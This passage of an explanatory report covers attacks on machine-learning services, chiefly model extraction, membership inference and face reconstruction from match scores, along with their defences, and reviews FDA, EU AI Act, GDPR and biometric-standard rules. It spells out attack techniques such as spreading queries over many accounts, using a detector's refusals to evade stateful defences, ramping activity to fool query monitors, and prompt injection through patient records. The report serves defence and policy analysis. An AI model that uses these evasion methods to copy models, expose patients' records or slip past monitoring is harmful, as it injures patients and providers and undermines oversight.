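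| Watermarks and dataset inference | What the owner can prove later | Open sale of a copy | Extra work, with no protection beforehand |
| Robust training and smoothing | The model itself | Adversarial examples | Lower accuracy, more computing |

Membership inference can take a single query, so rate limits and monitoring are unlikely to catch it. The provider has to counter it by returning less information in each response or by training the model with differential privacy.

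### The price of a query

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists face comparison at $0.001 per image for the first million images a month. At that rate, 100 comparisons cost 10 cents and 100,000 cost $100. New customers can receive up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 comparisons.

An attacker can rebuild one person's face from match scores with a hundred queries. Raj and colleagues copied a gallbladder model with 5,000 queries, which would cost $5 at $1 per 1,000 queries. A diagnostic service could charge far more, but even at $1 an image the attacker would pay $5,000, possibly less than radiologists would charge to label the same images.

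Only tight rate limits slow attackers down. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists limits for each account in each Region (a geographical group of data centres). The default for several image operations is five requests per second. At that rate, 100 queries take 20 seconds and 100,000 take less than six hours. Customers can ask for a higher limit, and AWS explains how to exceed a regional limit by spreading requests over several Regions. Limits like these mainly protect the servers from overload.

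An attacker can get around any per-account limit by opening more accounts. Checking each customer's identity makes this harder. A company that sells to a few hundred hospitals can check identities more easily than one that accepts anyone with a credit card.

The provider can also limit failed attempts against each target. A bank could count every failed comparison against one customer's enrolled face, regardless of which phone or account it came from. In Kim and colleagues' tests at a threshold of 99, few attacks succeeded with a small number of queries, and the success rate rose sharply only after about 50. Locking the face login after ten failures would therefore stop most of these attacks. However, anyone who can start a login in a customer's name could lock that customer out by failing on purpose. This defence doesn't carry over to model extraction, where the attacker can learn from any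 input and there is no single target to protect.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. The puzzles get harder as an account extracts more information, which is estimated with a measure from privacy research. The answers stay accurate, but because the difficulty is set separately for each account, an attacker could keep the puzzles easy by spreading queries across many accounts.

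### Rounded scores and bare labels

Rounding is the simplest way to return less. The table applies it to the three queries that earlier recovered a logistic regression model exactly.

| Input | Exact probability | Rounded reply | ln(p / (1 − p)) from the rounded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2689 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6225 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

Solving the equations now gives b = −2.20, w₁ = 1.35 and w₂ = 2.60, where the true values are −2, 1 and 2.5. The copy is still usable. For the input (1, 1), it gives a probability of 0.85 and the original gives 0.82, so both assign the same label.

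The attacker can also remove the rounding error with more queries. If they raise the first feature from 1, the reply changes from 0.3 to 0.4 when the feature reaches about 1.381. The exact probability at that point must be 0.35, which gives an accurate equation again. If the attacker finds this point by repeated halving, each equation takes roughly ten queries instead of one.

Returning only a label is like rounding the probability to 0 or 1, so the output changes only where the probability crosses 0.5. An attacker can still search for inputs at which the label changes, so withholding scores slowed the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues but did not stop them.

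Even rounded scores can reveal whether an unusual patient's record was in the training data. If the API in the earlier AUC example rounded scores to one decimal place, about 93% of the models trained with the unusual record would return 1.0 for it, compared with only 9% of those trained without it. A score of 1.0 would be about ten times as likely if the record was in the training data. A single label would reveal almost nothing, because it would almost always be the same whether or not the model was trained on the record. But an attacker could add noise to the record and measure how much is needed to change the label, which is a rough substitute for the missing score.

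Hiding scores helps most in face recognition, where it prevents the 100-query attack unless the attacker has another source of scores. *Do Not Return Similarity* (Tan and Zhou, 2019) describes a self-service machine at the Chinese entry and exit bureau that displayed the similarity score on its screen. An attacker could enter someone else's ID number, present different faces and write down the score after each failure. None of the five AI developers Tan and Zhou asked considered such scores sensitive.

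### Looking for suspicious queries

Query monitoring relies on attackers' queries being different from those of ordinary customers. PRADA, an early detector of model extraction, measures the distances between queries from one account. According to *FlowGuard* (2026), it then tests whether those distances follow a bell curve. The distances between ordinary images tend to follow one, while those between images designed to explore a model's boundaries often don't.

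Blacklight tries to detect searches for adversarial examples, which usually require many nearly identical images. It reduces each image to coarse colour levels, computes short codes for many segments, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. If a new image's fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one, the service refuses to classify it. Blacklight compares each image with queries from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. Its developers reported that no attack they tested succeeded. They also estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the fingerprints to be cleared each day.

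*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that defeated Blacklight and three similar defences by using their refusals. From each refusal, the attacker learns that two images were too similar, so a few early queries show how different later ones need to be. The attack then uses larger steps or random changes, just enough to avoid refusal while still making progress. The researchers adapted six existing attacks in this way. Against each of the four defences, the best adapted attack raised the success rate from nearly zero to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate when the researchers modified the defences.

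A stricter similarity rule would refuse more honest queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper limits on how many attacks a similarity-based detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms. The trade-off could be especially bad in medicine. Chest X-rays look broadly alike, neighbouring slices of a CT scan are almost identical, and a clinic may send the same image again after a network failure. Refusing these queries could delay a patient's diagnosis.

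Some attacks don't produce the near-duplicate queries that a similarity detector flags. The 100 face images that Kim and colleagues fixed in advance, for example, contain no near-duplicates. A provider might notice the same 100 faces being compared with one customer after another, but the attacker could prepare a new set for about 10 cents. A transfer attack is even harder to notice, because only the finished image reaches the service.

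### One attacker with many accounts

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that existing detectors of model extraction kept separate records for each user, so an attacker could evade them by spreading queries over many accounts. Researchers have tried to make this harder. *D-ADD* (2025) describes a detector that classifies an account from 64 queries or fewer, so an attacker would need thousands of accounts to avoid detection. *FlowGuard* proposes ignoring accounts and checking whether each query looks like real data. This should help against artificial inputs, but a rival hospital could evade the check by sending real scans.

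The most thorough test of monitoring across accounts used chatbot conversations. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, developed several detectors on a million real user messages, then ran them on 17 later weeks of messages not used to design them. The simulated attacker sent about 1,640 queries a week in total from 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user's.

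The detectors summarise the topics each account asks about and compare them with those from the previous four weeks. They look for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted together, and raise an alarm if the group stands out more than almost any group of ordinary users did in the past. One version gives more weight to accounts with large shifts. Another considers only whether the shifts point in the same direction. The table gives the share of weeks in which each version caught the attacker.

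| Attacker's queries | Weighted by size of shift | Direction of shift only |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a public dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary messages | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' messages, with extra weight on maths | 0% | 4% |
| Real users' messages chosen at random | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% |

In an earlier test on the development data, detectors that examined each account separately caught almost none of these attacks. Evading the better detectors made the attacks less effective. A small model gained 10.4 percentage points on a maths test after training on 3,000 answers from the easily detected attack, but only 4.4 points with the best attack that evaded every detector. The gain was smaller because the attacker had to use queries on messages that did little to improve the copy, or had too few useful messages that looked natural.

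These figures don't show how well such a monitor would work on a large service. The attacker's accounts made up 14–50% of those monitored, and at 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Attackers can also increase their activity slowly, so the monitor comes to treat it as normal. This tactic cut the direction-only detector's success from 98% to 32%.

The monitors detect a coordinated change of topic, whatever its cause. When Khilar simulated honest customers running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. A group of hospitals evaluating a diagnostic model before buying it could trigger a false alarm for the same reason. However, a rival copying a chest X-ray model would send chest X-rays like every other customer, so the monitors could miss it.

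Some attackers forward queries from real users. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of an operation that forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If those requests follow the same pattern as other users' requests, the provider can't detect the operation from the queries alone.

Comparing queries across customers also creates a privacy risk. If a service refuses any image that closely resembles one from another customer, someone who holds a patient's scan could submit it and learn from a refusal that a hospital had already sent it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* warns that extraction detectors would have this kind of weakness if they kept a shared log.

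### What monitoring can never detect

Khilar also proves a limit on how often a monitor that sees only the queries can catch an attacker, however sophisticated the monitor is. Suppose a group of honest accounts behaves exactly like the attacker's accounts in 5% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. The monitor can't treat the two groups differently, so it can catch the attacker in at most 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, of weeks.

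Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) shows that an attacker can sometimes disguise queries even if no honest customer wants to copy the model. The theorem concerns defences that decide whether a customer is an attacker by analysing the distribution of their queries. It rests on four conditions:

- The defence is efficient, meaning that its computing time doesn't grow impractically fast with the size of the problem.
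- A decision tree of reasonable size could compute the same answers as the model.
- The defence satisfies a basic form of completeness, which means that it lets honest customers use the model freely.
- A mathematical problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard, even for algorithms with a great deal of time. The problem is to find a secret string of zeros and ones from many equations about it, when some of the answers are wrong.

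Under these conditions, the defence can't be guaranteed to stop every efficient attacker. The proof uses queries that look ordinary to an efficient observer but that the attacker can interpret using secret information. The attacker chooses the queries without using earlier answers, so a monitor that checks for a step-by-step search wouldn't find one.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a monitor may still catch most real attackers, who are often careless. The theorem doesn't apply to other controls, such as checking customers' identities, limiting the number of queries or returning less information. It also doesn't provide a practical way to copy a radiology network, because the proof concerns a mathematical class of models and particular input distributions.

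### Deliberately altered answers

A provider can also add noise to its scores so that a copy trained on them is less accurate. Suppose a chest X-ray service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to scores from 0 to 100, and reports a finding as present at 15 or above, Lunit's default threshold. A patient whose true score is 14 would then have a 31% chance of receiving a false finding.

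The attacker could submit the same image 100 times and average the replies, which would reduce the noise to 0.2 points. The service can prevent this by always adding the same noise to its reply for a given image. But training a surrogate on thousands of images also averages out much of the noise, so the noise may hinder the doctor more than the attacker.

More selective methods alter only the answers that would be most useful for copying the model. The method in *QUEEN* (2024) limits how many queries in a sensitive region of inputs receive unaltered answers. That may be acceptable for a service that tags holiday photos, but a doctor cannot tell whether a patient's scan falls in that region, and the patient needs an unaltered answer either way. Some methods keep the label correct and change only the scores, but a hospital that uses scores to decide which scans to read first would still put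 patients in the wrong order. Zhao and colleagues consider protection and performance particularly difficult to balance in high-stakes uses.

Altering the output can work better for services that return an embedding, a list of numbers describing the input, such as a face template. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) proposes transforming embeddings differently for each account. An honest customer uses one account, so all their embeddings get the same transformation and remain comparable. An attacker who pools embeddings from several accounts must first convert them to a common form. *ADAGE* (2025) tested the idea on models that analyse networks of connected data. With two accounts, stealing the model took about 162 times as much computing as training it from scratch, and with 20 accounts it took 1,107 times as much. A diagnosis can't be transformed this way, because "90% pneumonia" has to mean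 the same thing in every hospital.

### Evidence after a theft

If prevention fails, the owner may still be able to prove that a suspicious product is a copy. One method is to watermark the original by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a competitor's model gives the same answers, it was probably copied. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) notes that thieves may be able to remove watermarks or make them ineffective.

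Watermarks can also conflict with protection against adversarial examples. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) explains that smoothing a model's outputs to make it more robust can remove some watermarks. Conversely, a watermark that is hard to remove implies that some models are inherently difficult to make robust. Developers who watermark a diagnostic model are also deliberately training it to give wrong answers, so they must make sure that no patient's scan ever triggers one.

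Dataset inference lets an owner test a suspected copy without a watermark, by checking whether it responds differently to the original training data than to similar data that neither party used. The difference may be too small to detect for one ordinary record but can become clear over many. In the invented AUC example, the ordinary record's score averaged 2.1 when the model had been trained on it and 2.0 when it had not, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If a copy preserved that difference, the averages for 1,000 training records and 1,000 others would differ by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A model that protects patients' privacy well may show a smaller difference, which would give its owner weaker evidence.

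Both methods require access to the suspect model. A company selling a copied diagnostic product has to let customers query it, so the original model's owner can test it too. However, the owner cannot test a surrogate that a fraudster uses privately to prepare altered scans.

### Making the model harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for small changes to images that mislead the current model, then train it to give the correct answer on the altered images. In 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, this raised the larger network's accuracy under a strong white-box attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later methods have improved on these results. Adversarial training takes much more computing than ordinary training, and it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that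 the developers didn't try.

New defences often perform better in their developers' tests than in other people's. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) tested nine published defences against attackers who trained a surrogate on the defended model's answers. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. Some defences stop white-box attacks only by making the model's gradient useless, so an attacker who doesn't need that gradient can still succeed.

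Randomized smoothing does come with a guarantee. The service makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the most common answer, that answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier for AUC, and p must be above one half. R is the certified radius, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values. The service can only estimate p from the noisy copies, so it uses a cautious lower value, and the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

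If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. An attacker could change one number by 0.58, or 100 numbers by 0.058 each, without changing the answer. But a 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each by just 1/255, which nobody would see, moves the image by 1.52, well outside the radius. To cover a change of 16/255 to every number, σ would have to be more than 10, and the noise would hide the image completely.

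A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If the model misses a tumour, smoothing can certify that it will still miss the tumour after small changes to the scan. The certificate doesn't protect against someone submitting another patient's scan or adding instructions to a chatbot's input.

The noise also lowers accuracy. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of images from a large photo collection at a radius of 0.5, whereas ordinary networks of the same design label about three-quarters of such images correctly. The loss could be worse in radiology, because noise may hide a hairline fracture or a small nodule more easily than a dog or a car. Each answer also requires many runs of the model, often thousands for a certificate.

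Developers of face recognition can instead change how the model arranges its templates. Kim and colleagues tested a model trained to spread them more evenly, which makes it harder to describe a face with only 100 scores. Their attack succeeded 41.33% of the time against this model, compared with 89.27% and about 85% against two ordinary models with the same architecture, so the defence helps but is still far too weak to rely on alone.

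### What doctors need to see

Confidence scores and explanations help doctors notice a model's mistakes, so a company that hides them to protect its model may weaken the human check against altered scans. Scores of 80 and 16 may both count as positive findings, but a radiologist would probably trust them differently. A heat map can show that the model based its answer on a medical tube instead of the lung.

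Explanations can also make copying much easier. Suppose the logistic regression model with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.5 returns its score along with how strongly each feature affects the log-odds. The explanation is the list (1, 2.5), so the attacker learns both weights from one query and can calculate b from the score. Without the explanation, the attacker needs three queries, or 1,001 if the model has 1,000 features.

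In 2018, Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker who receives gradients as explanations can learn a two-layer neural network using a number of queries that doesn't depend on the number of input features. In their experiments, copying models from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than using predictions alone. Heat maps in radiology software are often much coarser than full gradients, so they probably reveal less.

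Reza Shokri and colleagues later found that explanations based on gradients can reveal whether a record was in the training data. These explanations show how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in the input, and a model is often less sensitive around the records it was trained on. A heat map explaining a diagnosis, like the score returned with it, could therefore reveal that a patient's record was used in training.

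A service can reduce the conflict by giving different people different replies.

| Who receives the reply | What they see | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customer | Pass or refusal | Many attempts on one account |
| Radiologist | Scores and heat maps for the hospital's own patients | A stolen login or a dishonest colleague |
| Technician installing a system | Scores and image quality for test faces | Test access that stays on after installation |
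| Developer with a self-service account | Labels or rounded scores | Slow copying |

The server has to enforce these differences. If it sends every score and the app merely hides them, an attacker can read them from the app's traffic. A hospital's server could also check that each scan belongs to a registered patient and return the detailed reply only once. This would barely inconvenience a radiologist but would prevent someone with a stolen key from submitting thousands of outside images.

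The technician's role matters because installers have a good reason to see scores. One developer Tan and Zhou interviewed believed that face recognition machines had to display scores so that managers could tell whether poor light or a shadow was causing failures. A maintenance mode that works only with test faces would meet that need without revealing scores for the public's enrolled photographs.

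Tailoring API replies to each user's role doesn't stop people who misuse a legitimate role. A rival company with a clinic's API key gets the same replies as the clinic. The service's own developers may also see scores that are hidden from customers. A bank can limit this risk by discarding each score as soon as its server has made the decision, but this leaves less evidence for investigating a suspected fraud.

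## What regulators and standards ask for

Providers can choose whether to adopt most of the defences described above, unless a law requires them. Regulators publish guidance that explains how they interpret the law but leaves companies free to comply in other ways. Technical standards are also voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract makes them compulsory. As of December 2026, most documents that name specific attacks on models are guidance or standards. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, whose security requirements don't yet apply to medical or face recognition systems.

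### The US law on connected medical devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding US rule on the security of medical devices. It became law on 29 December 2022 and took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide. It covers any company that uses one of the main FDA application routes to sell a "cyber device" in the US.

A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyberattack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the second condition broadly. A link to a cloud server counts, and so does a USB port, even if the maker never meant the device to go online. A diagnostic model that American clinics reach through an API would therefore normally qualify, if the company sells it as a medical device. The company must:

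- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing those that outsiders report;
- maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure;
- release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- list the device's software components, including open-source ones.

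The statute doesn't name any attack on models. "Reasonable assurance" is broad enough to cover model extraction or membership inference, but the duty to release patches suits ordinary software flaws better than these attacks. A company can patch a flaw that lets strangers save files on its server, but if confidence scores expose a patient's record, it has to return less information or retrain the model, and retraining can change the model's diagnoses.

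Section 524B applies when a company submits an application, so it covers an older device only if the maker changes the device enough to need a new application. It doesn't cover research tools such as MONAI Label.

The FDA can refuse an application that lacks the required information, and it began doing so in October 2023, according to MedDeviceGuide. The site also lists a $9.8 million settlement that Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, reached in July 2025. The settlement resolved the first case about medical device cybersecurity under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the US government.

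The FDA issued the current version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it covers more devices than the statute does, including those that never go online or that companies can sell without applying to the FDA first. It recommends a threat model, security testing and clear instructions for hospitals. Where appropriate, those instructions should explain what the device logs during a security event and how software can analyse the logs. The logs might not reveal membership inference, because the FDA's examples of security events, such as login attempts and unusual network traffic, don't include suspicious queries to a model.

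### Seven AI risks in an FDA draft

The FDA lists risks specific to AI in a separate draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published on 7 January 2025. The draft recommends what companies should include in applications to sell AI-enabled devices. It is not binding, and every page is labelled "Not for Implementation".

| FDA's term | What the attacker does | Related attack |
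|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds false or altered data | Corrupting the training data |
| Model inversion/stealing | Uses forged or altered data to infer details from a model or replicate it | Model inversion, model extraction |
| Model evasion | Alters inputs to cause a wrong classification | Adversarial examples |
| Data leakage | Exploits vulnerabilities to reach training data or users' inputs | Breaking into the server |
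| Overfitting | Deliberately overfits a model, which makes it easier to attack | Adversarial examples |
| Model bias | Manipulates training data or exploits known biases | Corrupting the training data, adversarial examples |
| Performance drift | Gradually shifts the data the model receives | Corrupting the inputs over time |

The draft puts inversion and stealing in one item, although inversion can expose a patient and stealing mainly harms the model's owner. They also need different defences, because differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record but doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model. A company could therefore address only one and appear to have dealt with both. The description is also too narrow, because an attacker doesn't need forged or altered data; Raj and colleagues copied a gallbladder model using real ultrasound images.

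The draft doesn't list membership inference by name. A reviewer could include it under data leakage, but the draft describes that as someone exploiting a vulnerability to access data. In membership inference, the attacker usually has the record already and needs only the model's ordinary answer. Overfitting makes this attack easier. The draft treats overfitting as something an attacker does to a model, but developers usually cause it by accident.

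The draft suggests controls such as differential privacy, watermarking, adversarial training and access controls. It also asks companies to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy from differential privacy or adversarial training. Its examples don't include rate limits or less detailed replies, which are among the simplest controls for an API.

The draft recommends security tests including fuzz testing, which sends malformed inputs to see whether the software fails, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither would necessarily reveal a weakness to extraction or membership inference, which use valid inputs. The specialists would have to test for those attacks specifically.

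The FDA also wants companies to publish a summary of each device, including the type of model and the size and source of its training data. This helps doctors judge whether the device suits their patients, but it could also help an attacker choose a surrogate model and suitable queries. The risk is probably small if the company only discloses that the model is a convolutional neural network. Naming a public dataset would help the attacker more, because they could download images like those used in training.

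The draft was still unfinished in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made completing it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

### The industry's longer list

Reviewers and companies can also consult *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515, 2025), a consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the report describes 15 types of threat, including membership inference, model inversion, adversarial inputs, tampering with a model's outputs, and compromised software from suppliers.

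The FDA has recognised CR515 since 19 February 2026, so a company can declare in its application that it followed CR515, which can save it from devising its own methods. FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026) describes this as a choice, so manufacturers don't have to follow CR515.

A voluntary document can still affect how the FDA reviews applications. Eric Henry, an adviser on quality compliance, told Alyx Arnett of *24×7 Magazine* that he had seen the FDA copy text from recognised standards into letters about deficient applications. Hogan Lovells has noticed a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft and the recognition of CR515. The firm sees these questions directly because it advises device makers, but it gives no figures.

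CR515 is a consensus report, which AAMI issues faster and with less review than a full standard. Henry considers it a valuable list but criticises it for not explaining how its advice fits into the processes companies already use to develop medical software. Two companies could both claim to have considered membership inference when one had measured the risk to each patient and the other had written a paragraph about it. Henry therefore advises hospitals to ask which threats a company modelled and what the device logs.

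### Proposals for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a non-binding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that advise patients. It is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what the agency expects from companies.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA suggests testing devices in ten areas, one of which is whether a device stays within its intended role. Testers would try prompt injection, other adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off topic. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests.

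The tests would cover the finished device as patients or doctors use it. This matters for prompt injection because a language model that resists attacks when tested alone may still follow instructions hidden in a patient's record or a web page that the device gives it.

The FDA would match the amount of evidence to the risk, based on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In its examples, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk and advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high risk. Neither factor accounts for how much an attacker would gain. An attacker might have little reason to interfere with insulin advice but a strong financial reason to target a lower-risk tool that recommends a particular product.

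The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a firm paid to help companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that monitoring catches failures no advance study could predict and that the cost of studies before launch can bankrupt a company. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. As a security measure, reviewing a sample of conversations could reveal a planted document that changed many answers, but would probably miss an attack on one patient.

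The law firm Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. In October, the FDA made drafting guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year. RAPS reports in *GenAI* that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, so the agency has conflicting advice to consider.

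### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty falls mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake") and "confidentiality attacks".

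The Act doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but the phrase could naturally cover extraction, inversion and membership inference. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose duties of their own.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the EU AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and was in force by 29 July 2026. The table applies the new dates, given in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, to some of the deployments compared earlier.

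| Deployment | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police face search | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | High-risk, with duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity | Excluded from the high-risk biometric uses |
| Detection of financial fraud | Excluded from the high-risk uses in credit scoring |

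The third row shows a large gap. The Act treats remote biometric identification, which picks a person out from many, as high-risk, but exempts systems used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be. This distinction makes sense as protection against surveillance, but it exempts the bank's selfie check, and such checks have the clearest record of actual crimes. Financial and data protection law still gives banks general duties to secure their systems, but Article 15 won't require the company that supplies the face check to address adversarial examples.

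Under Article 111, the duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. The Omnibus clarifies this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A diagnostic model that first went on sale in early 2028 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

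### Two sets of EU rules for medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has been binding since May 2021. It requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software, and to specify the security measures that users' computers and networks need, including protection against unauthorised access. It doesn't mention attacks on machine-learning models.

The AI Act will add requirements from August 2028. A manufacturer can combine the documents for both laws, and the same independent assessor can check them, but device makers have still complained of duplication. Mondaq, a legal publisher, described the provisional agreement on the Omnibus in May 2026 as a "partial compromise" for medical devices, in contrast to machinery. In December 2025, the European Commission had separately proposed applying the AI Act's requirements to medical devices only through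 the medical device rules. If the EU adopted that proposal, Article 15 would no longer directly bind the maker of an X-ray model.

European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, to turn the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in Article 15 into specific requirements. According to the law firm COBALT, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems because such standards, the assessment systems and the Commission's guidelines were still in development.

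Once the standard is final and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. The draft does not create that presumption, so a company deciding whether to round its confidence scores cannot yet find a definite answer in either the Act or a harmonised standard.

### When a trained model counts as personal data

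The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It binds organisations that handle personal data, and gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. A hospital's scans are clearly personal data, but it is harder to decide whether a model trained on them is too, because its parameters are numbers rather than a list of patients.

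The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the idea that such models are always anonymous. Authorities should consider each model individually, taking into account all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant:

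- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The test applies to every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough. Knolle and colleagues studied models that exposed a few patients. A provider that reported only the average risk would have weak grounds for calling such a model anonymous. The Board lists membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data among the attacks that a provider should consider testing for.

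An authority's decision on whether a model is anonymous may also depend on whether the public or only a few employees can query it. Rate limits and less detailed replies can therefore support a claim of anonymity as well as hinder attackers. They are not enough to establish anonymity, because the provider still has the parameters and could attack the model directly.

If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model itself. The provider needs a legal basis for storing and using it, must keep it secure, and may have to respond when a patient asks for their data to be deleted. Removing one patient's influence from a trained network can be difficult. The Opinion guides national authorities and doesn't directly bind companies, but a company that ignores it risks a dispute with the authority that enforces the GDPR.

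In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. A clinic with only API access could therefore be in a different position from the company that trained the model. In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to Orrick, the Omnibus on AI made a more limited change, extending the legal basis for using data to detect bias, which is a separate question from whether the finished model is anonymous.

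### What face recognition tests measure

Companies that sell face checks often cite ISO/IEC 30107-3, a voluntary international standard for testing liveness checks, whose current edition dates from 2023. A customer can require a test in its contract. Testers present printed photographs, screens or masks to the camera and count how often the system treats them as a real person, and how often it rejects real people.

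ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires separate error rates for each type of fake. Suppose a tester tries 100 printed photographs and 100 silicone masks, and the system accepts none of the photographs but 20 of the masks. The average error rate is 10%, but the report must show the 20% for masks. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so a claim that a product was tested under it means little without the results.

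A fraudster can bypass the camera by feeding a false video into the software, as the criminals did in the Shanghai tax fraud. CEN/TS 18099, a voluntary European specification published in 2024, covers such injection attacks. Testers insert fake material, such as a deepfake, through a tool such as a virtual camera, and check whether the system detects it. A product that does well in tests where fakes are shown to the camera can do badly in this one, because a system that recognises the texture of a paper photograph may not detect that the camera is virtual.

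NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation measures how accurately software matches faces. Developers submit software voluntarily, and NIST runs it on its own collections of images. NIST reports the false match rate and how often the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. In the main test, the impostors are other people whose photographs nobody has chosen or altered to fool the system. A related NIST programme tests whether software can detect fakes and morphs, which blend two people's faces.

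None of these tests covers attacks through match scores, because no tester collects 100 scores and tries to rebuild an enrolled face. The tests could affect the last step of such an attack, when the fraudster has to print the reconstructed face or insert it into the video. But a service could get excellent results in all of them and still return enough information for the 100-query attack.

ISO/IEC 24745, a voluntary standard on protecting biometric data, addresses the problem more directly. One of its aims is to prevent anyone from turning a stored template back into the original face or fingerprint. But an attacker can use match scores to reconstruct the original without stealing the template.

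In 2001, BioAPI, an industry specification for biometric software, warned that an attacker could use match scores to improve a fake biometric sample step by step, and recommended returning scores only in coarse increments. In 2004, the researcher Andy Adler showed that an attacker could still regenerate images from these rounded scores. A tester could check in minutes whether a service returns scores to callers who don't need them.

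### General standards for AI security

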